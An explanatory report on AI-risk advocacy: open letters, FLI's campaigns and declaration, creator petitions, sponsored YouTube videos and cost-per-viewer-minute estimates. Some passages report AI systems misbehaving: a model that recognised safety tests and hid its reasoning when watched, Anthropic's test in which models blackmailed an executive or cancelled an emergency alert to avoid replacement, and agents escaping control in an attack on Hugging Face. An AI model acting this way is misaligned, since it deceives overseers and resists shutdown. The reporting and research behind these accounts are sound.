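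Some of the signatories had little in common, as the comments next to their signatures show. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Neither should be counted as a supporter of a slowdown.

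The companies responded faster than they had to any earlier letter. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) quotes statements by OpenAI and Anthropic in favour of the idea. Meta declined to comment, although its chief AI scientist had signed.

Employees may have more influence over AI companies than princes and Nobel laureates do, since a company can't easily replace its senior researchers, and they know its systems from the inside. But the letter's requests of the companies were also more modest than FLI's, and some of the companies' leaders had signed it. Altman suggested in a podcast interview on the day of publication that AI development might need to slow down, and the attack on Hugging Face had already forced the companies to discuss the matter. Axios attributes the growing support for a slowdown to that summer's leaps in AI capabilities.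 The letter gave supporters a common text, and it may have made it easier for governments to raise the subject. Statements of agreement don't show whether it made any company train its models more slowly.

### Protect What's Human

FLI makes a different case in its advertising than in its letters. On 9 February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, a campaign for AI regulation. News reports put the cost at $8 million, but *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) gives this as the most FLI might spend. The campaign began with a six- or seven-figure sum in each of Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. About 30 million people live in these states, so the full $8 million would be roughly 27 cents per person.

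In *Protect what's human*, Combs describes two of the advertisements, each 60 seconds long. In one, a narrator wonders whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers, coaches and first dates that shaped their parents, and whether they will be able to think for themselves. Machines can't raise children, the narrator says, and "we should have a say". The other advertisement, about work, praises the hands that built America and argues that the same hands must build what comes next, because a machine can't take pride in a hard day's work. It ends, "Protect what's human, regulate AI."

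The narrators speak about children, work and human skill, and neither Hardin nor Combs quotes them on extinction or superintelligence. The launch had the same emphasis. Aguirre said that AI was already destroying jobs and influencing young minds. Megan Garcia, who had sued an AI chatbot company after her 14-year-old son took his own life, endorsed the campaign and called for laws to protect families.

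FLI has an obvious reason to advertise this way, since the public worries more about jobs than about extinction. Researchers have since compared how well the different messages work. FLI may also reason that a law making AI companies liable for harm would restrain them, whatever voters' reasons for wanting it. But those reasons could matter later, because a state legislature might satisfy parents with age limits for chatbots without restricting the development of superintelligence. People who have only seen these advertisements would also have no particular reason to name AI when the Observatory asks what could cause human extinction.

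Hardin's announcement contains a budget and a list of states but no estimate of how many people would see the advertisements. Hardin also claims that large majorities in all five states already strongly support regulation. If so, the campaign had little room to raise support and mainly needed to make voters care enough to act on it. FLI could have tested whether it did by asking people in the five states and in similar states, before and after the advertisements ran, how highly they rank AI among political issues. New laws would be weaker evidence, because several of the five states were already considering AI bills when FLI chose them.

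FLI also wanted to make AI an issue in the 2026 elections, where political action committees with money from the technology industry were backing opponents of regulation. On 5 November, after the midterms, its *Media room* published a statement on the Senate results by Michael Kleinman, its head of US policy, titled "The pro-human movement is winning". Voters choose senators for many reasons, so we can't tell from a favourable result how much the advertisements contributed.

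### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

During the campaign, FLI helped form a much wider alliance. On 4 March 2026, FLI and its partners published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which lists 34 principles under five headings: human control, the concentration of power, the protection of human experience, personal liberty and the accountability of companies.

The ban on superintelligence proposed in October 2025 is among the 34, with the same two conditions. The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) also lists an off-switch for powerful systems, a ban on systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown, and tests before release for harms such as an increase in suicidal thoughts. Executives would face criminal penalties if their products caused catastrophic harm, and AI could never become a legal person.

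The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists more than 40 organisations. Some, such as ControlAI and PauseAI, exist to warn about AI, but many do not. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America and the Institute for Family Studies all endorsed it. Bannon and Beck signed again, this time with Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate and former presidential candidate.

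The coalition is broad partly because FLI's list is long. A union worried about jobs and a church worried about people falling in love with chatbots can each find a principle they care about. The Center for AI Safety had reached agreement the opposite way, by leaving almost everything out of its statement. But we can't tell from an endorsement of FLI's list which principles an organisation would fight for. A teachers' union that endorses all 34 may put its political effort into children's use of chatbots and none into superintelligence.

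Cuthbertson reports that the organisers of the declaration deliberately left out representatives of the AI industry, who had signed earlier appeals. This protected the declaration from the suspicion, raised about the 2023 statement, that it was marketing. It also meant that no signatory could carry out the demands directly, which left them to lawmakers. FLI later invited supporters to Washington for a one-day Pro-Human Assembly, which more than 650 people attended.

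The public could join through petitions. Ekō built *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026) around the declaration and promised to deliver the signatures to policymakers and company executives, so that lawmakers could point to a public mandate. The petition's villains are billionaires such as Musk and Altman, and its complaints include disinformation, surveillance and rising energy bills. It only briefly mentions the possibility that AI could "wipe us out".

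A second version, Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026), has a goal of one million signatures. Ekō claims that companies explicitly design some of the most powerful systems to resist being stopped, but it names no such system. The text that people sign is milder. They support a future in which AI serves humanity, and they call on governments to protect dignity, creativity, work and relationships and to hold AI companies accountable. Few people would object to this, so one million signatures would show broad unease about AI, but not that one million people want the declaration's ban on superintelligence.

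The Center for AI Safety started its own petition in 2026, this time with a specific demand, which its earlier statement had lacked. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. The organisation recruited YouTube creators rather than professors. They include the engineer Mark Rober and the animation studio Kurzgesagt, and the organisation advertises that they have more than 300 million subscribers in total.

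This is a sum of subscriber counts, so someone who follows five of the creators counts five times. Many of those subscribers will never see the pledge. The creators also signed for different reasons. One mentioned the attack on Hugging Face, another the environment, and a third misinformation. But the petition has one practical advantage over the earlier letters, because it asks for a postal code, which the organisers use to send each signature to the signer's own representative. A member of Congress has more reason to listen to 500 voters from the district than to a much larger number of people around the world.

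### Grants for creators and local groups

FLI also pays online creators to talk about AI through its Digital Media Accelerator. It set up the programme because it thought public understanding of AI was still limited and creators could explain the subject in terms their audiences understand.

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Digital Media Accelerator* offers funding to creators who already have a following and want to raise awareness of AI risk, and to people with a promising idea for reaching a new audience. FLI is especially interested in creators who will cover the subject regularly. Its examples of projects it might fund include a series of explanatory YouTube videos, a TikTok account with daily AI news, a podcast for general listeners and a newsletter that explains new safety research.

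Creators must tell their audience that FLI supports them, in whatever way suits the platform. FLI also influences the subject matter by choosing which applications to fund. In September 2026 it gave priority to three topics: the race to replace people with AI, harmful incidents involving advanced systems, and how humanity could lose control of AI. FLI's television-style advertisements leave out the third topic. A ten-minute video, unlike a 60-second advertisement, has time to explain why engineers might be unable to control a system they have built.

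At the planned rate of $100,000 a month, the Accelerator would cost $1.2 million a year, less than 3% of what FLI spent in 2025. A separate programme pays for more traditional organising. Granted AI, a directory of funding opportunities, lists its grants as $100,000 to $500,000 each, up to $5 million in total, for non-profits that educate particular groups about AI or organise the public locally. Projects can last three years, but FLI releases money after the first year only if it is satisfied with the progress. FLI has also run contests, including one with five prizes of $10,000 each for the best creative explanation of superintelligence.

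Grants let FLI reach people who would never subscribe to its newsletter, through someone they already trust. But they also make results harder to measure. The Accelerator had funded 30 projects by April 2026, but that number doesn't measure how many people they reached. Views would be a better measure, but FLI would still need to know what the creators would have done without the money. FLI prefers applicants who already have a following and an interest in AI risk, and they might have made the same videos anyway.

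## Who explains AI risk on YouTube and other video platforms?

Three kinds of channel explain AI risk. Specialist channels cover little else. Podcasts publish long interviews, mostly for people who already follow AI. General science channels discuss AI only occasionally, but they have by far the largest audiences, and campaign groups have started to pay some of them to cover it.

### The channels

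Robert Miles has been making videos about AI safety for about ten years, partly with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. Marcus Abramovitch's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), which tries to compare the cost-effectiveness of such videos, estimates that people had spent about 31.6 million minutes on Miles's channel by September 2025. Abramovitch also asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and all of them mentioned Miles first. They were probably interested in the subject already, so their answers don't show that he is widely known. Another creator replied that Miles may simply be easy to remember, because he started early and shows his face. Three of the people Abramovitch asked said that they work in AI safety because of Miles's videos. This suggests that a fairly small channel can matter by recruiting researchers, which view counts don't measure.

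Rational Animations makes animated explainers and had received almost $4.4 million in grants by the time of Abramovitch's estimate, most of it from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large American funder. Drew Spartz spent about $100,000 and a year of his own time on his channel, Species. He used to cover AI industry developments and now tells stories, some about how superhuman AI could take over the world. The career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours runs AI in Context, whose presenter, Aric Floyd, told Abramovitch that one video had cost about $126,000, including staff time.

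Nathan Labenz's interview podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, covers AI in general and earns substantial revenue from sponsors and YouTube. Labenz says he gets more engagement from people who only listen, so his YouTube figures understate his audience. On Doom Debates, another interview podcast, Liron Shapira argues with his guests and asks each for their "P(Doom)", the probability they give to an AI catastrophe.

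Some of those guests share his fears but reject the remedies campaigners propose. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the security consultancy Gladstone AI, calls a treaty a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expects governments to act only after an AI incident has killed people. A 90-minute conversation has room for such disagreements, but most viewers don't stay that long. One podcaster told Abramovitch that people watch an average of 12% of his most popular interviews, compared with about 40% of a good 12-minute video.

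The general science channels include Kurzgesagt, a German animation studio, and SciShow, which Hank Green co-founded and often presents. The Philadelphia Inquirer also lists the hosts of Veritasium among the creators AI safety groups have approached, which does not mean they have agreed to work together. People subscribe to these channels for physics or biology, so a video on AI reaches many viewers who would not have looked for one.

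The audience figures for these channels and videos count different things.

| Channel or video | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzgesagt | 25.6 million | Subscribers, October 2026 |
| Veritasium | More than 20 million | Subscribers, April 2026 |
| Species | More than 300,000 | Subscribers, April 2026 |
| Robert Miles | About 31.6 million | Estimated minutes watched, whole channel, by September 2025 |
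| Most popular Species video | 10 million | Views, by Spartz's account |
| SciShow episode sponsored by ControlAI | 1.8 million | Views by April 2026 |
| Another creator's video paid for by ControlAI | 1.6 million | Views by April 2026 |
| ControlAI's own videos from 2025 and 2026 | Just over 8,000 | Views in total by April 2026 |

Spartz's most popular video has more than 30 times as many views as his channel has subscribers, so nearly all of its viewers must have found it without subscribing, most likely because YouTube recommended it.

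### Two ways to explain the same danger

What happens if companies simply carry on building more powerful AI? Two recent scripts answer this question very differently.

Luisa Rodriguez (2026) begins *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, by explaining that slowing down AI would slow only the work on more powerful models. Many people think it means switching off ChatGPT, but she explains that they could keep using today's models exactly as before.

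Rodriguez then uses OpenAI's Astra model to show why companies can't be trusted to slow down on their own. OpenAI found that Astra was extremely good at hacking and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks. But the safety testers noticed that the model recognised about half of their tests as tests, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real use. When they told Astra that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of it. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway, which she blames on competition between the companies.

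A sceptical viewer can look up each of these events, but Rodriguez simplifies. She correctly says that OpenAI's safety rules allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. She then puts a much blunter version, about cutting corners, in quotation marks as if OpenAI had written it.

Rational Animations takes a dramatic approach in a video it made with ControlAI. In *RA x ControlAI video what if AI just keeps getting smarter*, Frost and Miotti describe a timeline that runs from today's chatbots to AI with godlike abilities, "vastly smarter than all of humanity combined", and argue that such systems would pose a significant risk of extinction. The early part of the timeline has already happened and the rest is extrapolation, but the video presents both as one timeline, so a casual viewer may not notice where the evidence stops. The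 video does show where Frost and Miotti think the race is heading, which is useful for viewers who have only heard why companies find it hard to slow down and may still wonder why slowing down would matter so much.

Spartz's takeover stories go further by describing particular events. Vivid detail makes a story easier to believe but less likely to come true as told. If a story has five steps and each has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole story has a 0.7⁵, or about 17%, chance of happening. Storytellers can fairly reply that many different stories lead to the same ending, so the ending may be much more likely than any one of them. Viewers would need to hear that reply to judge the story properly.

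The same channel can use both styles. *Will AI kill everyone?*, jai's script for an earlier Rational Animations video, covers what the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, have said about the danger. It names the speaker behind each warning, so viewers who hear that AI "could figure out how to kill humans" also hear that this is Geoffrey Hinton's opinion.

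### Who pays for a sponsored video, and who writes it?

An organisation sponsors a video when it pays an independent creator to make all or part of it. The best-known sponsor in this field is ControlAI, whose founder, Andrea Miotti, says that much of the public now gets its information from creators. The gap between 8,000 views on ControlAI's own channel and 1.6 or 1.8 million for a sponsored video seems to support his claim.

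SciShow's episode on AI drew more views than any video on ControlAI's own channel, but a SciShow episode on another subject would have done so too. ControlAI paid to reach SciShow's audience, and many people watched the episode because they already watch SciShow. The view counts alone can't show whether those viewers cared about the message.

ControlAI also wants viewers to act after watching. One collaboration was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", and the SciShow episode sent people to ControlAI's tools for contacting politicians. The number of people who used those tools would be a better measure of success than views.

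Sponsors' influence on scripts varies. For the Rational Animations video, the channel's writer Arthur Frost and Miotti adapted the script from *The Compendium*, a long online text about extinction risk, and ControlAI gave extensive feedback over several rounds. The result is closer to a joint production than to a sponsored video that gives the channel's independent opinion.

The SciShow episode, *We've Lost Control of AI*, is harder to classify. In *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), Jason, who blogs at fromjason.xyz, objects that the whole video was ControlAI's advertisement, not a video SciShow had planned anyway with an advertisement placed in it. He also notes that Green read the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement almost word for word but left out "extinction", a word ControlAI's page used three times.

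If Jason's account is right, Green changed the signatories' sentence about the risk *of extinction* from AI into one about risk from AI, which almost anyone could accept. The essay is hostile throughout and gets some facts wrong. For example, it claims that the Nobel laureates had signed a different document, but Hinton and Demis Hassabis, who both have Nobel Prizes, signed this one.

Green's views may explain the omission. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he takes all sides seriously, then added, "I lean toward, 'it's silly to think AI would kill us'". He also said he is a very optimistic person and that the technology is very weird. He wants his viewers to hear a range of opinions. On his personal channel, he has done unsponsored interviews with Nate Soares, Senator Bernie Sanders and critics of the AI companies' hype.

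ControlAI paid for a video on a channel whose best-known presenter, Green, doubts ControlAI's central claim. Neither side had to lie, because someone can think that companies are losing control of AI and that governments should step in without expecting everyone to die. But viewers who trust Green may assume that he shares the sponsor's fear, and they could not learn from a paid episode that he leans the other way.

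The programmer Carl Brown, who runs the channel Internet of Bugs, answered the episode with a video titled *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts*. He disputes the episode's comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project and accuses ControlAI of drawing attention away from present problems such as disinformation. Brown says that ControlAI had earlier approached him about working together, and that he disliked what he found when he looked into it.

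A sponsor can also ask for much more control than ControlAI had over these videos. On 5 September 2026 the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder published a video about an offer she had turned down. *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), retells her account. A lobbying organisation that would not name its funder offered her a high fee to warn that AI will destroy humanity. It had already written the script, chosen the papers she should cite and decided how frightened she should look. Her account can't be checked without the organisation's name, and one offer doesn't show how common such terms are.

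### What viewers have to be told

YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotion and then shows viewers a short notice at the start of the video. US consumer protection rules also expect people to disclose when a company has paid them to recommend a product. But those rules were written for commercial advertising, so it is less clear how far they apply to a video that asks people to write to their representative.

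As the previous section described, FLI requires its grantees to tell their audiences about the funding. The Center for AI Safety also sponsors videos and requires creators to label them as sponsored, according to Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology site.

A sponsorship label doesn't show how much the sponsor paid, where the sponsor gets its own money, or whether it read the script beforehand. A video with a joint script, like Rational Animations', could carry the same notice as one whose sponsor only provided money, though the difference would matter to most people.

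Hossenfelder claims that creators never disclose most of these deals. The best evidence of hidden payments so far concerns the other side of the debate. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026) identifies more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to share articles that mostly favoured the AI industry and sometimes attacked AI "doomers". Most of the posts did not mention a sponsor. One post named Build American AI, an industry-backed group that, according to 虎嗅网, also offers creators $5,000 for an optimistic video.

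The Midas Project, the watchdog behind Model Republic, campaigns on AI safety and so takes a side in this argument. It inferred the payments mainly from the links the influencers shared. Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics* adds that nothing conclusively connects the posts to Nvidia. The Midas Project did not examine AI safety groups in the same way, so its investigation can't show that they behave better.

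Companies are also hiring creators just to sell AI. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying influencers to convince you to use ChatGPT* reports that Instagram posts with OpenAI's partner hashtags rose from 61 in June to 141 in August. These posts show parents and fitness fans using a chatbot and make no argument about regulation, but campaigners have to compete with a much richer company for the same creators.

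### Training creators from outside the field

The Frame Fellowship tries to interest creators in AI without dictating individual videos. Fellows must devote 60% of what they publish during the eight-week program to AI's effects on society. Most had never encountered the vocabulary of AI safety before.

At the closing event in Berkeley, speakers advised the video makers to look for ideas in research papers, including those of the companies they hoped to see regulated. The papers are easy to get, and the companies can hardly dismiss their own research. But a newcomer may find it hard to tell an important result from an odd detail in a long technical paper.

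The 60% rule requires fellows to cover AI but lets them decide what to say about it. A fellow could meet it with eight weeks of videos about AI and office jobs and never mention extinction. That freedom probably makes the creators more believable to their followers, who would notice if a romance novel reviewer began reciting someone else's script. It also means that the organisers can't count every video as a warning about existential risk. The rule ends with the programme, so the programme's lasting effect depends largely on whether fellows keep making videos about AI afterwards.

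### Team Human

Team Human, the petition for a global slowdown introduced earlier, brings together far larger channels. More than 60 well-known creators lead the campaign, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Mario Joos, Oliver Gilpin and Drew Spartz founded it, and it began on 3 October 2026 with support from the Center for AI Safety. Its statement opens, "AI is moving faster than our ability to control it".

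On its website, Team Human explains how a slowdown might work. Governments would track the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, as they already track the ingredients of nuclear weapons, and restrict how and when companies build new systems. The United States, China and other major countries would slow down together, and an international watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check that they did.

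The campaign cites the Statement on Superintelligence and *Pacing the Frontier* as support. Diario TI points out that the letters' requests differ, so someone who signed either one has not necessarily endorsed Team Human's plan.

The Center for AI Safety has promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn. Team Human says no creator was paid for signing. But the Center separately pays for videos about AI safety, so a creator could sign without payment and still have a paid contract with the campaign's main supporter. Followers could judge the endorsements better if the campaign listed which signatories have such contracts.

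Team Human's total of 300 million subscribers counts some people several times, so the number of different subscribers could be far lower. It could be as low as 83.1 million, the number who subscribe to Mark Rober's channel, if everyone who subscribes to the campaign's other channels also subscribes to his. These figures also include accounts that their owners no longer use.

The five largest channels (Rober, Kurzgesagt, Rebecca Zamolo, Preston and The Infographics Show) account for more than half of the 300 million subscribers, so the campaign's reach depends heavily on what those five do. If a creator signs the statement without making a video about it, most of their subscribers will never hear of the campaign. In its press release of 8 October, the Center for AI Safety named Lindsay Nikole, Kyle Hill (2.8 million subscribers) and Species as creators who had published videos. None of the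 three is among the five largest channels.

Subscribing to a channel also doesn't show that someone agrees with its owner's politics. Most of Rober's followers came for his engineering stunts, and some are children. The press release repeats the 300 million figure but omits the number of signatures, which would be a much better measure of support. Even 300,000 signatures, a large total for a petition, would be only one for every thousand subscriptions.

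### From "blackmail" to "murder"

One of Spartz's videos was about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being switched off. Hardly anyone watched it at first. Then he found a detail deep in Anthropic's paper and changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, and the video reached 10 million views. He told this story to the Frame fellows as a lesson in presenting research.

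Before people click on a YouTube video, they see only its title and picture. If many of them click and then keep watching, YouTube suggests the video to more people, so a small early advantage can become very large. This can favour frightening videos even if nobody at YouTube prefers them, and a creator who tries a calm title and then an alarming one will soon find out which gets more clicks.

Spartz's story is still weak evidence of how much one word in a title affects views, because he did not show both titles to similar viewers at the same time. The video might also have gained views because AI was in the news that week, and creators have little reason to tell an audience about alarming titles that failed.

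In Anthropic's main experiment, published in June 2025, researchers put AI models in charge of email at a fictional company. From the messages, a model could learn that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him, and in the most quoted result this happened in 96% of runs. 虎嗅网 stresses the conditions that headlines and short videos left out, above all that the researchers had deliberately closed off every acceptable way for the model to protect itself. It adds that the models did not resort to blackmail in normal conditions and that nobody had observed the behaviour in real use.

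The detail Spartz found was presumably a second, more extreme scenario in the same paper, in which the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen and dangerous heat. An automatic alert had gone out to the emergency services, and the model could cancel it. Many of the models did, which in the scenario would have left the man to die. Anthropic itself described the set-up as extremely contrived.

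The title was misleading, even if Spartz explained everything correctly once the video began. Without a word such as "simulated" or "test", it suggests that an AI system had tried to kill a real person. The executive did not exist, the researchers had designed the situation to provoke the worst behaviour they could, and the video was mainly about something else. The word "murder" does have a basis in the story, since most people would use it if a person had cancelled the alert to keep their job.

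An explanation inside the video can't fully correct a misleading title, because far more people see the title than watch the video. If one person in twenty clicked, 10 million views would mean that YouTube had displayed the title 200 million times. In 190 million of those cases, someone would have seen the word "murder" without the explanation.

By now, Spartz could have defended a more careful title just as well. The attack on Hugging Face is a documented case of AI systems escaping human control, so video makers can describe it accurately in a title and still expect people to click. Nobody died and the agents weren't trying to avoid a shutdown, so the attack doesn't confirm Anthropic's scenario.

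## How much attention does a dollar of video buy?

A funder with $100,000 for videos about AI risk could hire a small team for a year or pay for most of one expensive production. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (September 2025), Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to work out which kinds of video give more for the money. Both help direct grants at Manifund, a website that funds charitable projects. They wanted to imitate GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its calculations so that donors can check them and change the assumptions. They also had a practical interest in the answer, because videos were among Manifund's most popular projects and it might start a fellowship for creators, as Chen explains in Manifund's edition of the estimate.

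### The formula

The basic unit is the viewer-minute, one minute of video watched by one person. Abramovitch multiplies it by three weights to get quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVM), and divides by the cost:

QAVM per dollar = (views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost

| Weight | What it measures | A weight of 1 means | Suggested range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qa, audience quality | How much influence, money or talent the viewers have | A person picked at random from the whole world | 0.1 to 100, mostly 1 to 10 |
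| Qf, message fidelity | How important the message is and how well it comes across | The average Robert Miles video | 0.01 to 10 |
| Qm, message alignment | How closely the message matches what the funder wants to say | Exactly the funder's preferred message | −1 to 1 |

To set the fidelity weight, you ask how many minutes of a video you would exchange for one minute of a Miles video. If the answer is four, the weight is 0.25. The alignment weight depends on the funder's goals. Someone who mainly wants viewers to take jobs in AI safety might give 0.5 to a video calling for a pause, while a PauseAI supporter would give it 1, so the same video has a different QAVM for each funder.

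Abramovitch collected views and video lengths from YouTube and assumed that people watch 33% of a video on average. Where creators sent him their own data, he used that instead. He valued unpaid work at the salary the creator could have earned elsewhere, because otherwise creators could improve their score by not paying themselves.

Abramovitch also subtracted income from advertising and sponsors. The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast, had cost about $750,000 over two years and earned about $500,000, so he divided by only $250,000, which roughly tripled its score. A podcast that broke even would have a net cost of zero and an infinite score, and he admits that the case "somewhat breaks" his formula.

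### From Robert Miles to the Super Bowl

For Miles, Abramovitch estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes and a cost of $1 million ($100,000 a year for ten years), which is about 31.6 viewer-minutes per dollar before weighting. Miles's audience weight was 12, by far the highest. His fidelity was 1 by definition, and his total weight was also 12, so his alignment must have been 1. Multiplying 31.6 by 12 gives about 379 QAVM per dollar.

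The $126,000 video from AI in Context dramatised the written scenario *AI 2027*. 80,000 Hours, which runs the channel, put its cost at about $160,000 in a review published on 24 December 2025. The direct costs had hardly changed, so most of the difference comes from the value 80,000 Hours placed on about 450 hours of staff time. By the time of the review, people had watched the video for 1.4 million hours. A second video, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, cost slightly more and drew less than a third of the viewing time.

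Rational Animations had received $4.4 million in grants and spent more than all the other channels in the comparison combined. It had the most views but ranked eighth in attention per dollar, with or without the weights. Figures published by Michael Dickens, a commenter who recalculated the rankings, imply that it got roughly 20 to 35 viewer-minutes per dollar.

| Video or channel | Cost counted | Time watched | Viewer-minutes per dollar, unweighted |
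|---|---|---|---|
| AI in Context, *AI 2027* video | About $160,000 | 84 million minutes | 525 |
| AI in Context, Grok video | About $174,000 | 25 million minutes | 144 |
| Robert Miles, original estimate | $1 million | 31.6 million minutes | 32 |
| Rational Animations | $4.4 million | Roughly 90 to 150 million minutes | 20 to 35 |
| 30-second Super Bowl advertisement | $8 million | 60 million minutes | 7.5 |

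The Super Bowl figure is based on 120 million people each watching for half a minute, and excludes the cost of making the advertisement. Two other ways of spending the money would buy a similar amount of viewing time. Paying people the average world income of about $6 an hour to watch videos would buy 10 minutes per dollar. Promoting an existing video on YouTube, at about three cents for a 15-second view, would buy about eight minutes.

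Abramovitch and Chen's main finding is that good AI safety channels produce 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar, which they also describe as 2.5 to 5 hours. That description is misleading because the minutes are weighted. Miles's 379 QAVM correspond to only 32 minutes of actual viewing. The comparison with paid viewing also uses weighted minutes for the channels but unweighted minutes for the alternatives, except that Abramovitch multiplies the Super Bowl audience by three because most of it is American. Without weights, Miles's videos still buy about four times as much viewing time per dollar as the Super Bowl advertisement, and the *AI 2027* video buys about 70 times as much.

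### How much depends on the weights?

Miles's high score depends almost entirely on his audience weight. If his viewers were weighted at 4, like Rational Animations' viewers, his score would fall from 379 to 126, below the headline range.

Abramovitch based the weight of 12 on his informal poll of about 50 people, in which Miles's name always came first. He later said that four of the 50 worked in AI safety and the rest were mostly people he met around Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, and at a social event called Taco Tuesday. This is a poor way to find out who watches Miles. His better argument is that many of Miles's viewers came from Computerphile, a computer science channel popular with technically minded students. Trading firms pay a lot to advertise to such viewers because they want to hire them, and AI safety groups want to hire them too.

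Michaël Trazzi, who makes interviews and TikTok clips about AI, objected to the total weight of 0.1 that Abramovitch gave his TikTok account. Abramovitch set it low mainly because he thinks short clips convey little and reach less valuable viewers. Trazzi replied that most of his viewing time came from clips of one to four minutes and that 61% of his audience was over 35. He first proposed a weight of 2, then lowered it to 1 after another commenter found his fidelity score implausible. With Trazzi's corrected viewing time, the account scores 16 QAVM per dollar at Abramovitch's weight and 160 at Trazzi's. A score of 160 would put it within the range for good channels.

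Ignoring viewing time changes the order even more. When Dickens ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217 and AI in Context second with 36. Miles got 7 and Rational Animations 5. This ranking gives a glance at a clip the same weight as half an hour of explanation, but ranking by viewing time counts the hundredth minute as much as the first, which isn't obviously right either.

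One commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than four million watch for an hour. The total viewing time is similar, at 200 million and 240 million minutes. Abramovitch was unsure about that choice, but would prefer five or six million people watching for an hour to the 100 million. Drew Spartz of Species supported him by citing advertising prices, saying that a view of a short clip earns between a tenth and a hundredth as much as a view of a long video. Advertisers have money at stake, so their prices are useful evidence of influence, but they pay to reach people who buy things, and people who don't may still write to a politician.

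Chen thinks that using a random person anywhere in the world as the baseline may inflate the scores. He trusts the relative rankings more than the value of one QAVM, but the disputes over Miles and TikTok are about those rankings.

### Disputed data

Discussion of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum also revealed large errors in the underlying numbers. Trazzi counted 4.15 million viewer-minutes on TikTok, about ten times the original estimate, which raised his unweighted result from 18 to 160 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch had asked him for viewing time but received only view counts, and had estimated the viewing time from the average length of a clip.

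They also disagreed about the cost. Trazzi wanted to count only the $8,000 for four weeks of grant-funded work, but Abramovitch counted all 13 weeks in which Trazzi had posted clips, at $2,000 a week. Abramovitch's approach is fairer to creators who paid themselves from the start.

Abramovitch had used 17 million views and a cost of $500,000 for the Future of Life Institute's podcast. Trazzi pointed out that the views belonged to FLI's whole YouTube channel, and that about 12 million of them came from three videos on autonomous weapons and nuclear war. He counted roughly one million for the podcast. If the $500,000 paid only for the podcast, the original figure was about 17 times too high. Abramovitch agreed that this estimate was very uncertain and said he was waiting for FLI's own data.

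Trazzi also disputed the assumption that people watch a third of a podcast, because viewers watched only 12% of his own interviews. At that rate, a podcast's score would fall by almost two-thirds. Abramovitch replied that he had replaced the assumption with real data wherever creators supplied it. The assumption seems about right for long videos, since viewers watched 29% and 35% of the two AI in Context productions.

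Miles corrected the estimate's figures for his viewing time and costs. He reported 46.4 million minutes on his own channel and estimated another 97.3 million for his appearances on Computerphile. He also said he had received only about $300,000, based on a search he ran with an AI tool. He calculated that the estimate had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8.

Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include the income Miles had given up to make videos. The estimate is 46 viewer-minutes per dollar if we keep that cost and count only Miles's own channel, and 479 if we use the $300,000 and include all the Computerphile videos. The higher figure leaves out his unpaid time and whatever Computerphile spent on filming and editing.

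Trazzi said several podcasts in the comparison also bought some of their views through advertising. He had noticed videos with 20,000 views and only 50 likes, 20 to 40 times fewer than he would expect. He argued that if nearly all views are bought, the formula just measures the price of YouTube advertising. Abramovitch saw no problem, because he counts advertising as a cost and advertising works badly unless people also find the video on their own. However, Chen accepted that people shown a video as an advertisement are probably less interested than those who choose it, so bought views should get a lower audience weight.

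### Would the next dollar do as well?

All these figures are averages over money already spent, but a funder needs to know what an additional dollar would achieve, as Abramovitch acknowledges. Returns can vary widely between videos. The two AI in Context videos cost about the same, but the second brought in less than a third as much viewing time per dollar. It had been online for three months less, though 80,000 Hours reports that views of both had largely tailed off.

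The first video could have failed. 80,000 Hours expected it to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views, and it got 8.9 million. With 50,000 views of the same average duration, it would have produced about three viewer-minutes per dollar, fewer than a Super Bowl advertisement. A comparison of well-known channels mostly leaves out projects that failed. One commenter pointed out that funders who want to judge AI safety videos as a whole would also have to count the channels that collapsed or never found an audience.

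Liron Shapira, whose channel Doom Debates ranked near the bottom, thinks the method is unfair in the opposite direction. He argued that new channels spend money early to gain an audience later. Abramovitch refused to include growth forecasts because every creator would predict high growth. That is a sensible rule for a ranking of past results, but a funder deciding on a grant has to forecast growth.

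### Watching, learning and acting

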